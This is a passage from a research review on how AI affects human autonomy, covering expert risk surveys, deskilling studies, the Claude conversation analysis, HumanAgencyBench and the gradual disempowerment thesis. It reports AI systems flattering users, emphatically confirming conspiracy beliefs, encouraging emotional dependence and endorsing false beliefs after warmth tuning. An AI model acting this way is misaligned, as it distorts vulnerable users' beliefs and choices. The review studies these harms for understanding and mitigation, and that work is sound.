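Average scores don't show how experts spread their points. An expert who put every point on "substantial" would produce a score of 3, and so would one who put half on "negligible" and half on "catastrophic". The study therefore also reports the share of points placed on "catastrophic", which it treats as the probability of a catastrophe.

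Power centralization ranked near the top on this scale. The category covers concentration of control and the resulting unfair distribution of benefits. Under business as usual, it scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, and the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, they put the chance at 11%.

Loss of human agency ranked below the five risks that Saeri and colleagues list as most severe under business as usual. The fifth, false information, scored 3.44, so loss of agency scored no higher. Mitigations lowered every risk's score by at least 0.36 points, so loss of agency scored about 3.1 or below with them. Its chance of catastrophe with mitigations was between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five, including power centralization, stayed above 10%.

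Within these bounds, the gap between the two risks could be large or very small, but the experts didn't dismiss loss of agency. A 5% chance of a catastrophe within five years, despite some effort by governments and companies to prevent it, would be alarming if accurate. The rating also reflects more than a small group's view, since 127 of the 272 experts claimed knowledge of loss of agency, compared with 80 for power centralization.

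In written comments, one expert expected people to delegate more and more to the same AI tools, owned by the two largest companies, which would weaken people's thinking and give the owners more influence. Surrender and concentration of control are one process in this account, so it is hard to say which category should get the points. Another expert chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because they expected it to be neglected, while the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within five years. This expert imagined society depending on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn off, and compared them to an invasive species.

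A third expert put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment. These are one person's figures, but they are not unusual given the panel's average. The same expert held users primarily responsible for the risk and wanted them to learn better habits of delegation. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, because their design choices determine how much autonomy users keep.

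For most of the 24 risks, the panel considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but developers and governance bodies the most responsible for acting. This seems right for the benefits ministry, because telling an official there to be more critical will not change her workload.

### Why the figures measure belief

Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has measured how often societies that adopt AI lose their autonomy. The estimate for power centralization is 18.0%, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and it would be no wider if all the experts shared the same mistake.

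The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and each of them rated the areas in which they specialise. Subject experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, but only to within an order of magnitude, which is weak support because an order of magnitude is the difference between 2% and 20%.

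The experts may also have interpreted the questions differently. The description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately brief, so one person could have imagined a few company guidelines and another a new regulator. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, and few people would consider it as bad as the end of democracy everywhere.

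A more basic problem is that the scale has no obvious place for loss of autonomy. It describes ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, financial loss, toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights, democratic norms and privacy. The diner who can no longer say why she lives as she does has suffered none of these. The planned society has no poverty and perhaps very few accidents, so only harm to rights or democratic norms could apply, and an expert would have to decide whether citizens who still hold free elections have suffered either.

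Judging by their comments, the experts seem to have dealt with this by translating autonomy into harms the scale could measure. One based a 10% chance of severe harm on suicides linked to emotional reliance on AI, and on people in some industries losing their sense of purpose. Another pointed to losses of more than $10,000 that had already happened by 2025. These harms are consequences of dependence, but dependence can also occur without them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

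A separate question, which did not use the severity scale, showed every expert all 24 risks and asked for up to three that concerned them most. Overreliance, the neighbouring category, came eighth on this list but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been thinking of concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture, or that risks outside people's own fields may come to mind more easily. The first explanation fits overreliance well, because the scale barely accounts for dependence. Power centralization was the second most common concern, chosen by 23.5% of the experts, but loss of agency was not in the top five, so these answers give little reason to assume that it also deserved a higher severity ranking.

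The five-year horizon probably also lowers the score. In the ministry, the loss became hard to reverse only after experienced officials had retired, which could easily take more than five years. An expert who expected humans to lose their autonomy by 2045 could therefore still give low figures for 2030.

The main sources in this debate have some contributors in common. Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, two of the three chapter leads of the *International AI Safety Report*, co-authored the Delphi study, as did several members of the report's writing group. Many of the study's co-authors also took part in it as experts. The report and the study are therefore no more independent of each other than the report and the UN panel are, though the overlap is not improper in such a small field.

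### What large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents to see which AI risks large companies describe. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The documents included an annual report from every company, along with statements on AI ethics and governance. A language model sorted the relevant passages into the repository's 24 categories, and people checked the results.

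A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response. Even by this lenient test, only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged loss of human agency, compared with 41 for discrimination and 35 for weapons and cyberattacks. Six acknowledged overreliance, and none acknowledged power centralization.

All four companies that acknowledged loss of agency were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and media. None of the 100 smaller companies in the sample mentioned it, so the estimate for the thousand largest is 0.4%, with an upper limit of 3.1%. Companies in exposed sectors acknowledged the risk slightly more often, but even in sectors the Delphi experts had judged extremely vulnerable to it, only 10% of the largest companies did so.

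The Delphi experts gave deployers, which build AI into their services or use it in their own work, an average responsibility of about 4.2 out of 5 for dealing with loss of agency. Almost all the large companies are deployers, but only 4% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk. In the benefits ministry example, the deployer sets the staffing levels and decides whether an official has time to disagree.

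A company that doesn't mention the risk in public documents may still discuss it internally, or require human review without explaining why. The search terms included "human oversight" and "human-in-the-loop", and 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure addressed. A bank that promises human oversight of loan decisions might want to protect the judgement of its staff, but it might equally want to catch software errors or hold an employee responsible for them.

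Companies also have little reason to mention a loss that falls on other people. Saeri and colleagues note that firms tend to disclose what threatens their own finances and neglect harms to markets, institutions and the public. Annual reports are written largely for investors, who may see a customer's inability to manage without a product as good news. The study included only listed companies, so it missed important ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Most of the documents came from searches in January and February 2026.

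Saeri and colleagues propose that large companies report on a small common set of risks, then on others that their sector is vulnerable to or that their role makes them responsible for. For loss of agency, this would work only if companies knew what to report, and the analyses describe that risk in several different ways.

| Analysis | What it means by autonomy or agency | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley discussion paper | Control over important decisions | Societies and the people who decide for them |
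| Kissinger and co-authors | Judging by one's own reason instead of deferring to unexplained conclusions | Humanity in general |
| Mitre and Predd (RAND) | Having a real choice about whether to defer to AGI | The public and those in charge of critical systems |
| Bengio and colleagues | Self-rule, consisting of authenticity and agency | Individuals first, and society more speculatively |
| United Nations panel | A concern grouped with cultural and individual flourishing and child safety | Individuals and cultures |
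| MIT repository, as used by Saeri and colleagues | Control over key decisions and the ability to shape a fulfilling life | Individuals |

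## How AI use affects individual judgement, skill and choice

The experts in the Delphi study made predictions, while other researchers have studied people who already use AI. These people include doctors working without their usual AI software, workers checking AI suggestions that contain deliberate mistakes, and people asking a chatbot whether to leave their partners. Most of these studies cover weeks or months, and each examines only part of autonomy.

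### Competence: what people can do unaided

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Writing a shopping list is a simple example. Offloading frees attention for other things, but someone who hands over a task every day gets no practice at it and may lose the skill. People may also stop looking carefully for whatever they expect a machine to point out.

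The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021. The same doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared only their unaided examinations, setting those from about three months before the software arrived against those from about three months after.

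The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues describe it as a 6% drop. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, and found advanced adenomas about as often as before, so the growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues also call the drop a fall in the ability to detect tumours, which might suggest, despite these figures, that the doctors missed cancers.

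The 19 doctors seem more likely to have changed how they paid attention than to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like, since they had almost 28 years' experience on average. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, mentions an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they watched colonoscopy videos with detection software on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the software to draw a box on the screen might keep waiting when it is off.

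The fall in the detection rate might also have had little to do with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds of detection were about 31% lower. Zhou suspects that other differences between the patients remained. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and doctors find less when they hurry this step.

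A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

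| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, so the doctors apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be real but temporary, because when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results do not come from opposing research groups.

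The Norwegian result is reassuring but not decisive. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different things, and a smaller loss remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced group reached that phase about two years into the study on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. A comparison group of doctors who never used the software would have helped to settle this.

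Training is a separate question because trainees have no established skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with detection software later performed better on their own. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the result.

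Evidence about thinking in general is weaker. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. They also did more cognitive offloading, which statistically accounted for the link. According to PsyPost (2025), the survey combined self-reports with performance tests, and Gerlich also interviewed 50 participants. Bengio and colleagues, however, describe the critical-thinking scores as self-assessments, which are a poor guide to ability because careful thinkers may be more aware of their own lapses. The journal corrected the paper in September 2025.

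Even with perfectly accurate scores, a survey taken at one moment can't show what caused what. AI use might weaken critical thinking, people who dislike thinking hard might use more AI, or a third factor such as age or education might affect both. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to use or avoid AI for some months, then testing everyone without it.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gathers similar findings from other fields. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model remembered their own text less well, and they still did worse when they later wrote unaided. In a three-year follow-up of drivers, those who relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory. Margondai and colleagues argue that people lose abilities they stop exercising, but they call the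 evidence "convergent rather than conclusive" because several of the findings come from preprints or are correlational.

### Agency: who makes the decision

People can fail to use skills they still have because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. They overlook problems that the machine fails to flag, and they act on its advice when it is wrong. Researchers documented both mistakes in aviation long before chatbots existed. The main causes seem to be a preference for mental shortcuts and a belief that the machine is more likely to be right.

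*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants extracted figures for greenhouse gas emissions from ten tables in company reports, with suggested answers already filled in. The researchers had planted four kinds of error, modelled on mistakes that language models commonly make. They randomly assigned participants to eight versions of the task, and had measured their attitudes towards AI in a separate survey a week earlier.

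People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. The finding about effort has stronger support, because researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and people who distrust AI may be more careful in general. It is also more useful to the benefits ministry, whose process likewise makes disagreeing with a recommendation more work than agreeing. The ministry's officials might be more careful than someone copying numbers from a table, because they have more at stake, but they are also under pressure to clear a queue of cases.

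Medical studies suggest that AI can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, reports that people reading medical images were much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Most of this evidence comes from simulated reading sessions, where readers know that no patient depends on them.

People can also trust AI too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this mistake in an experiment with 373 participants. In a randomised trial that Sánchez discusses, doctors worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors who simply deferred to the model should have scored much closer to 92%,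 so they don't seem to have relied on it too much. Some may have ignored good answers, and others may have asked poor questions. Whether people trust an AI system too much or too little seems to depend on the task, how the system presents its answer, and whether they will be held accountable for the result.

These experiments assign people a task. The largest study of what people hand over to AI in their own lives is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The study comes partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its co-authors include Douglas and Duvenaud, who helped develop the gradual disempowerment thesis.

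To protect privacy, language models did the reading. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user seemed malicious. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- **Reality distortion potential**: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
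- **Value judgement distortion potential**: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, or what matters.
- **Action distortion potential**: the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on personal values.

The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody values. A separate check looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say that she regretted taking the advice.

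The action scale relates most closely to agency. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common pattern among the moderate and severe cases was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a message or plan and the user appeared to use it unchanged, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users asked 50 or 100 times what to say to a romantic interest, and received wording, emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before replying. Signs of harm from delegating actions to Claude appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some of these users had sent a message and immediately regretted it, with "It wasn't me" a typical comment.

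These figures could be too low, because people who regret sending a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their count of actual harm as a lower bound. The figures could also be too high, because people have always asked friends what to text back, and most of them probably still made their own decisions about their relationships. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

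About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, compared with about 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly uses a chatbot to talk about her marriage.

### Authenticity: whose opinions they are

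AI systems that help people write may also influence their opinions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot that favoured one side of an issue. The suggestions shifted both the views expressed in the finished text and the writers' own views. The shift in the text could be just laziness, since accepting a sentence is easier than composing one. The shift in the writers' own views is more worrying for authenticity, because they may not have noticed that anyone was trying to persuade them.

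People can change their opinions without losing authenticity, as they often do after talking to friends or reading newspapers. Someone who could not be influenced would be a poor model of self-rule. On John Christman's account, the authenticity of the writers' new opinions would depend on whether they still accepted them after learning how they had formed them. An experimenter could test this by telling participants afterwards that the suggestions were slanted and asking for their views again. If most returned to their old opinions, the first change probably wasn't authentic.

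Open persuasion by AI also raises the question of whether influence reduces autonomy. In experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. But it can also correct false beliefs. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A person who gives up a false belief because of good evidence against it has probably gained autonomy, since she can now plan around the facts.

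How a model influences people depends partly on choices its developer makes after the initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained further to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a company that relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the increase in errors. Written instructions can also change a model's behaviour, and Sharma and colleagues used them to make a Claude model encourage dependence so they could find the situations in which it did so most readily.

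Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In the Claude conversations, sycophancy was the most common way a user's view of reality could become distorted, while outright invention was rare. The beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, Claude emphatically confirmed their suspicions, and the users built larger theories on the confirmation. Severe potential for distorted beliefs of any kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day.

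Signs of actual harm from distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still held these beliefs when the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of harm from letting Claude make moral judgements, although users often asked it whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was "toxic". But their method could detect such harm only if the user recognised it during the same conversation, and people who have absorbed someone else's values are unlikely to do so.

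Their definition is also broader than authenticity, since any inaccurate belief counts. A person with sincere values who is wrong about one date is slightly "disempowered" by this definition, though few philosophers would call that person less authentic.

Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it were also rated above average, while those with signs that the user regretted their actions were rated well below. This is a practical example of the problem with endorsement, because a company that trains its model on user approval would be rewarding it for misleading people who don't notice.

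It is less clear whether companies actually do so. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training to imitate human judgement. The model was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but a release alone wouldn't explain the gradual rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed, because fewer users complain about broken code when models improve.

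### Companion chatbots

Some companion apps now have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users that Bengio and colleagues cite, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, and fewer people mentioned companionship.

Findings on the effects of chatbots conflict. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and at least one found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Part of the disagreement may come from reverse causation. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so they would be over-represented among heavy users even if the chatbot helped them. The effects also appear to vary with the person and the product, so an average could hide that some users lose friends while others gain the confidence to make them.

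Dependence also occurs with general assistants. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about a million people at 700 million weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Another 0.07% showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment or the crises. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, but they see reason to worry that vulnerable people both use chatbots more and are more easily harmed by them.

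In the Claude conversations, emotionally attached users most often treated the chatbot as a therapist. About a quarter of the conversations with marked dependence on Claude came from people who had lost their other support. These people may have nobody else to turn to, so it would be misleading to compare the chatbot with a good friend or a good therapist. Specialist chatbots have produced small to moderate improvements in depression, and they are available at any hour.

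### How AI can widen autonomy

A man whose hands shake too much to type can dictate rough thoughts to an AI system and send his own letters again. A woman who can't follow a consent form for surgery can have the system explain it in plain words as often as she likes, without worrying about wasting the surgeon's time. In both cases AI supplies an ability the person lacked, so the worry about lost practice hardly applies. The man gains agency, and the woman gains competence that gives her a better chance of choosing the treatment she wants.

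Access to expertise is the best-documented benefit. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which AI systems made public health, medicine and science easier for lay people to understand and helped people discuss divisive topics constructively. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. A patient who lives hours from the nearest eye specialist could learn that she needs treatment while she still has a choice about it.

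Doctors can benefit too. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 participants, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The gain is mainly in health, but the lighter workload also gives radiologists time to talk to patients about what they want, provided the hospital doesn't cut staff in response.

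AI use can increase a person's autonomy in some ways and reduce it in others. A traveller who relies on a translation app may never learn Portuguese, but she can use the app to argue with her landlord in Lisbon. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that might reduce users' autonomy but not those that left users better able to run their lives, so their rates can't show whether Claude increases or reduces autonomy overall.

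### Short adjustment or lasting loss

Some anxiety about new tools has always been misplaced. Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar worries about calculators and search engines. People did lose some abilities, such as reciting long poems from memory, but few would give up writing to regain them.

Margondai and colleagues give three reasons why AI might differ from a calculator. First, an AI system can replace the judgement that arithmetic was meant to serve, not just the arithmetic. Second, many companies profit when people spend longer with a chatbot, whereas nobody designed calculators to maximise the time people spent using them. Third, an AI system can learn about its user and adapt to them. The commercial argument seems the strongest, and the thumbs-up ratings give it some support. Adaptation matters less when a system keeps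 no memory of its users.

They also distinguish between a person's present state and her underlying capacity. Someone who has accepted AI suggestions all morning may be in a passive frame of mind, which a break and some deliberate effort might reverse. Capacity comes from practice and fades over weeks to years without it. The Polish doctors might have been in a passive state without having lost any capacity.

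To distinguish a loss of skill from a change in habit or attention, researchers would need to test people before they start using AI, while they use it, and at several points after they stop, and compare them with similar people who never used it. If performance recovers within days, the cause was probably habit or attention. If it stays low, researchers should measure how long retraining takes, since people usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. Margondai and colleagues accept that this would also be true of skills lost to AI.

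Losing a skill can be serious even if people can regain it, depending on how much warning they get before they need it again. A pilot who needs a week to regain a skill will not have that week when the autopilot fails, but someone who has stopped comparing electricity contracts can take a weekend to do it.

Children are harder to study in this way, because a child who has always written with AI has no earlier level of skill to return to. Researchers would have to compare her with other children, who will also differ from her in many other ways. A person may also stop wanting her independence back. Margondai and colleagues predict that dependence can eventually feel like a preference, which a test of skill wouldn't detect.

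### Attempts to measure human agency

Researchers have no agreed measure of AI's effect on autonomy, partly because they don't agree on what autonomy is. Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. If people forget how to navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, they can still see their situation accurately and act on their values. Someone who counts competence as a basis of autonomy might worry more, at least about skills people would need if the technology failed. The effect is also hard to measure because outside researchers have little access to company data, and few studies have followed the same users for long.

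Sturgeon and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing AI assistants instead of people. Their benchmark, HumanAgencyBench, covers six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 user messages and another graded the assistants' replies. Replies start with 10 points and lose some for each fault. In the learning test, for example, a reply loses seven points for giving away the full answer and four for asking no guiding questions. The researchers tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

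| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the assistant needs | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, before an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
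| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for instance as a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, because they tended to steer users back towards conventional benefits. The models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, did best at correcting misinformation and worst at leaving important decisions to the user. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

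The grading seems reasonably consistent. The main grader, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the models tested, but graders from Anthropic and Google ranked the models in almost the same order. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average of several human raters, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. This may mean that o3 is a good judge, but it also shows that people agree little about what supports agency.

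The benchmark may not reward the right behaviour. A woman who has thought about two job offers for a month and wants the assistant to pick one may be using her autonomy when she asks. An assistant that refuses for her own good would score well, but its refusal looks rather paternalistic. A high score also doesn't show that users end up with more agency, since no real users took part. Each test consists of a single message and reply, whereas the widower's trouble developed over two years. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and advise developers against trying to maximise its scores.

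### Remedies for users and designers

In a reliance drill, an employer would periodically slip a wrong recommendation into the normal flow of work to see who caught it. In the benefits ministry, a manager might plant ten obviously mistaken refusals a month, and if officials signed nine of them, she would know that the human check had become a formality. Bengio and colleagues list such drills as a proposal and report no trial of their effect. A drill can reveal over-reliance, but an official who has only four minutes per file will probably keep signing anyway.

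Other proposals change the software. A system might ask for the user's own answer before it shows a suggestion, or vary the task to hold their attention. Research suggests that making people think deliberately can counteract shortcuts such as fixing on the first answer they see. People's first experiences with a system also strongly shape how they use it later, so showing them its mistakes on the first day might do more than warning them a year later. The annotation experiment also suggests making it as easy to disagree with the system as to agree. The ministry could require written reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including those where the official agreed with the system.

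Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. The doctors in the Polish study worked without the software on many days, and they found fewer adenomas on those days. If the effect was real, doctors may also need feedback on what they missed. Margondai and colleagues argue that systems should give people time and support to take control again, and that a person should become fully responsible only after showing that she is ready. This would be fairer to someone who has to take over suddenly from a failing machine, but the proposal is theoretical and they don't test it.

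AI literacy means teaching people to use AI well, including when to doubt it. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors with such training still followed wrong advice from a model. The training may have reduced their errors, but it didn't eliminate them. Literacy is also a weak defence against products designed to hold attention, because users don't know how the makers have tuned them.

All these remedies remove some of the convenience that made people delegate. A student who wants to finish an essay by midnight will not welcome a tutor that answers with questions, and she can easily switch to one that doesn't. Developers can build assistants that behave differently, as older Claude models' scores on social boundaries showed. But later models scored lower, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building assistants that turn down close relationships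 with their users.

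## The argument that whole societies could lose their say

People can come to depend on AI systems without their society losing its say. For that to happen, its companies, its government and the way its people form opinions would also have to change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen through a long run of ordinary improvements in AI, without machines ever seizing power. Later that year, Kulveit and colleagues published a version at a machine-learning conference under a blunter title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, so permanent disempowerment would count even if nobody died.

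Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour, thought and consent.
2. AI can replace what people contribute to each of them.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people first.
4. Institutions that no longer need people respond to them less.
5. A loss of influence in one domain weakens people's defences in the others.
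6. The result may be irreversible.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions stop responding to people. If machines took every job in a country but companies and officials still did what its people wanted, those people would still govern themselves. The argument could hold even with little competition, because people also delegate for convenience.

### Why institutions have needed people

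Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions working roughly in their favour. Some influence is explicit, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and exists because institutions need people to function. A government needs clerks to carry out its decisions and soldiers to obey orders. A company needs workers who turn up and customers with wages to spend. Culture also depends on people, because songs, religions and slogans spread from person to person, and an idea that ruined everyone who held it would have nobody left to pass it on.

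Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. It protects people even from rulers who don't care what they think. Mill's tsar, for instance, still needed officials willing to carry out his decrees.

One objection, which has some historical support, is that many institutions already serve people badly. Slave plantations depended on human labour more completely than any modern company does, yet they did not serve the labourers.

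The need for labour doesn't guarantee decent treatment, but the argument only requires that it helps. A ruler who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and, in a modern economy, to educate them, and workers who can withhold their labour can bargain for more. If AI removed the need for workers, people would be in a weaker position, though those with little influence today would have less to lose.

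### Whether AI can replace people, and how fast

Earlier machines also took over people's work, but they left other work that only people could do. Weavers' grandchildren, for example, became clerks and nurses. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could compete for almost any mental work, including new jobs as they appear. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone, so for a time an accountant would lose clients to another accountant with a better AI assistant.

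The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that inventing AI methods, building useful applications and adopting them each happen at their own speed. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they say, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations have to rearrange their work and regulators want evidence. Meanwhile, they argue, people and organisations remain in control, and have many ways to keep it besides checking every output, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

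Radiology fits this account well. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a position he has since withdrawn. Prospect magazine reported in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

These figures are good evidence that a machine's skill at a task doesn't quickly put the people who do it out of work. They come from one rich hospital, though, and AI has improved a great deal since. Headcount also doesn't show who makes the decisions. If the benefits ministry doubled its staff and all the new officials signed whatever the system recommended, the system would still determine who got the money.

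A slow pace is also a weak objection to a theory of gradual loss. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, grants that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose the "superintelligence worldview". In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they allow that their own view can look almost tautological and say they state it to contrast with that worldview. Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on a sudden superintelligence, so someone could accept most of both essays and still expect a slow loss of influence over fifty years. Slow adoption does provide time to notice the loss and respond.

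The replacement of human workers could also start slowly and then speed up. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms choose between human and AI workers as AI improves smoothly. Under some conditions, each firm gradually lowers its human share. Under others, firms staffed by people carry on until production by AI becomes cheaper, and then the whole industry switches at once. The two can occur in sequence, with unemployment rising slowly for a while before it jumps. The model's numbers are illustrative and not a forecast, but the model does show why a decade without a jump in unemployment would be poor evidence that none is coming.

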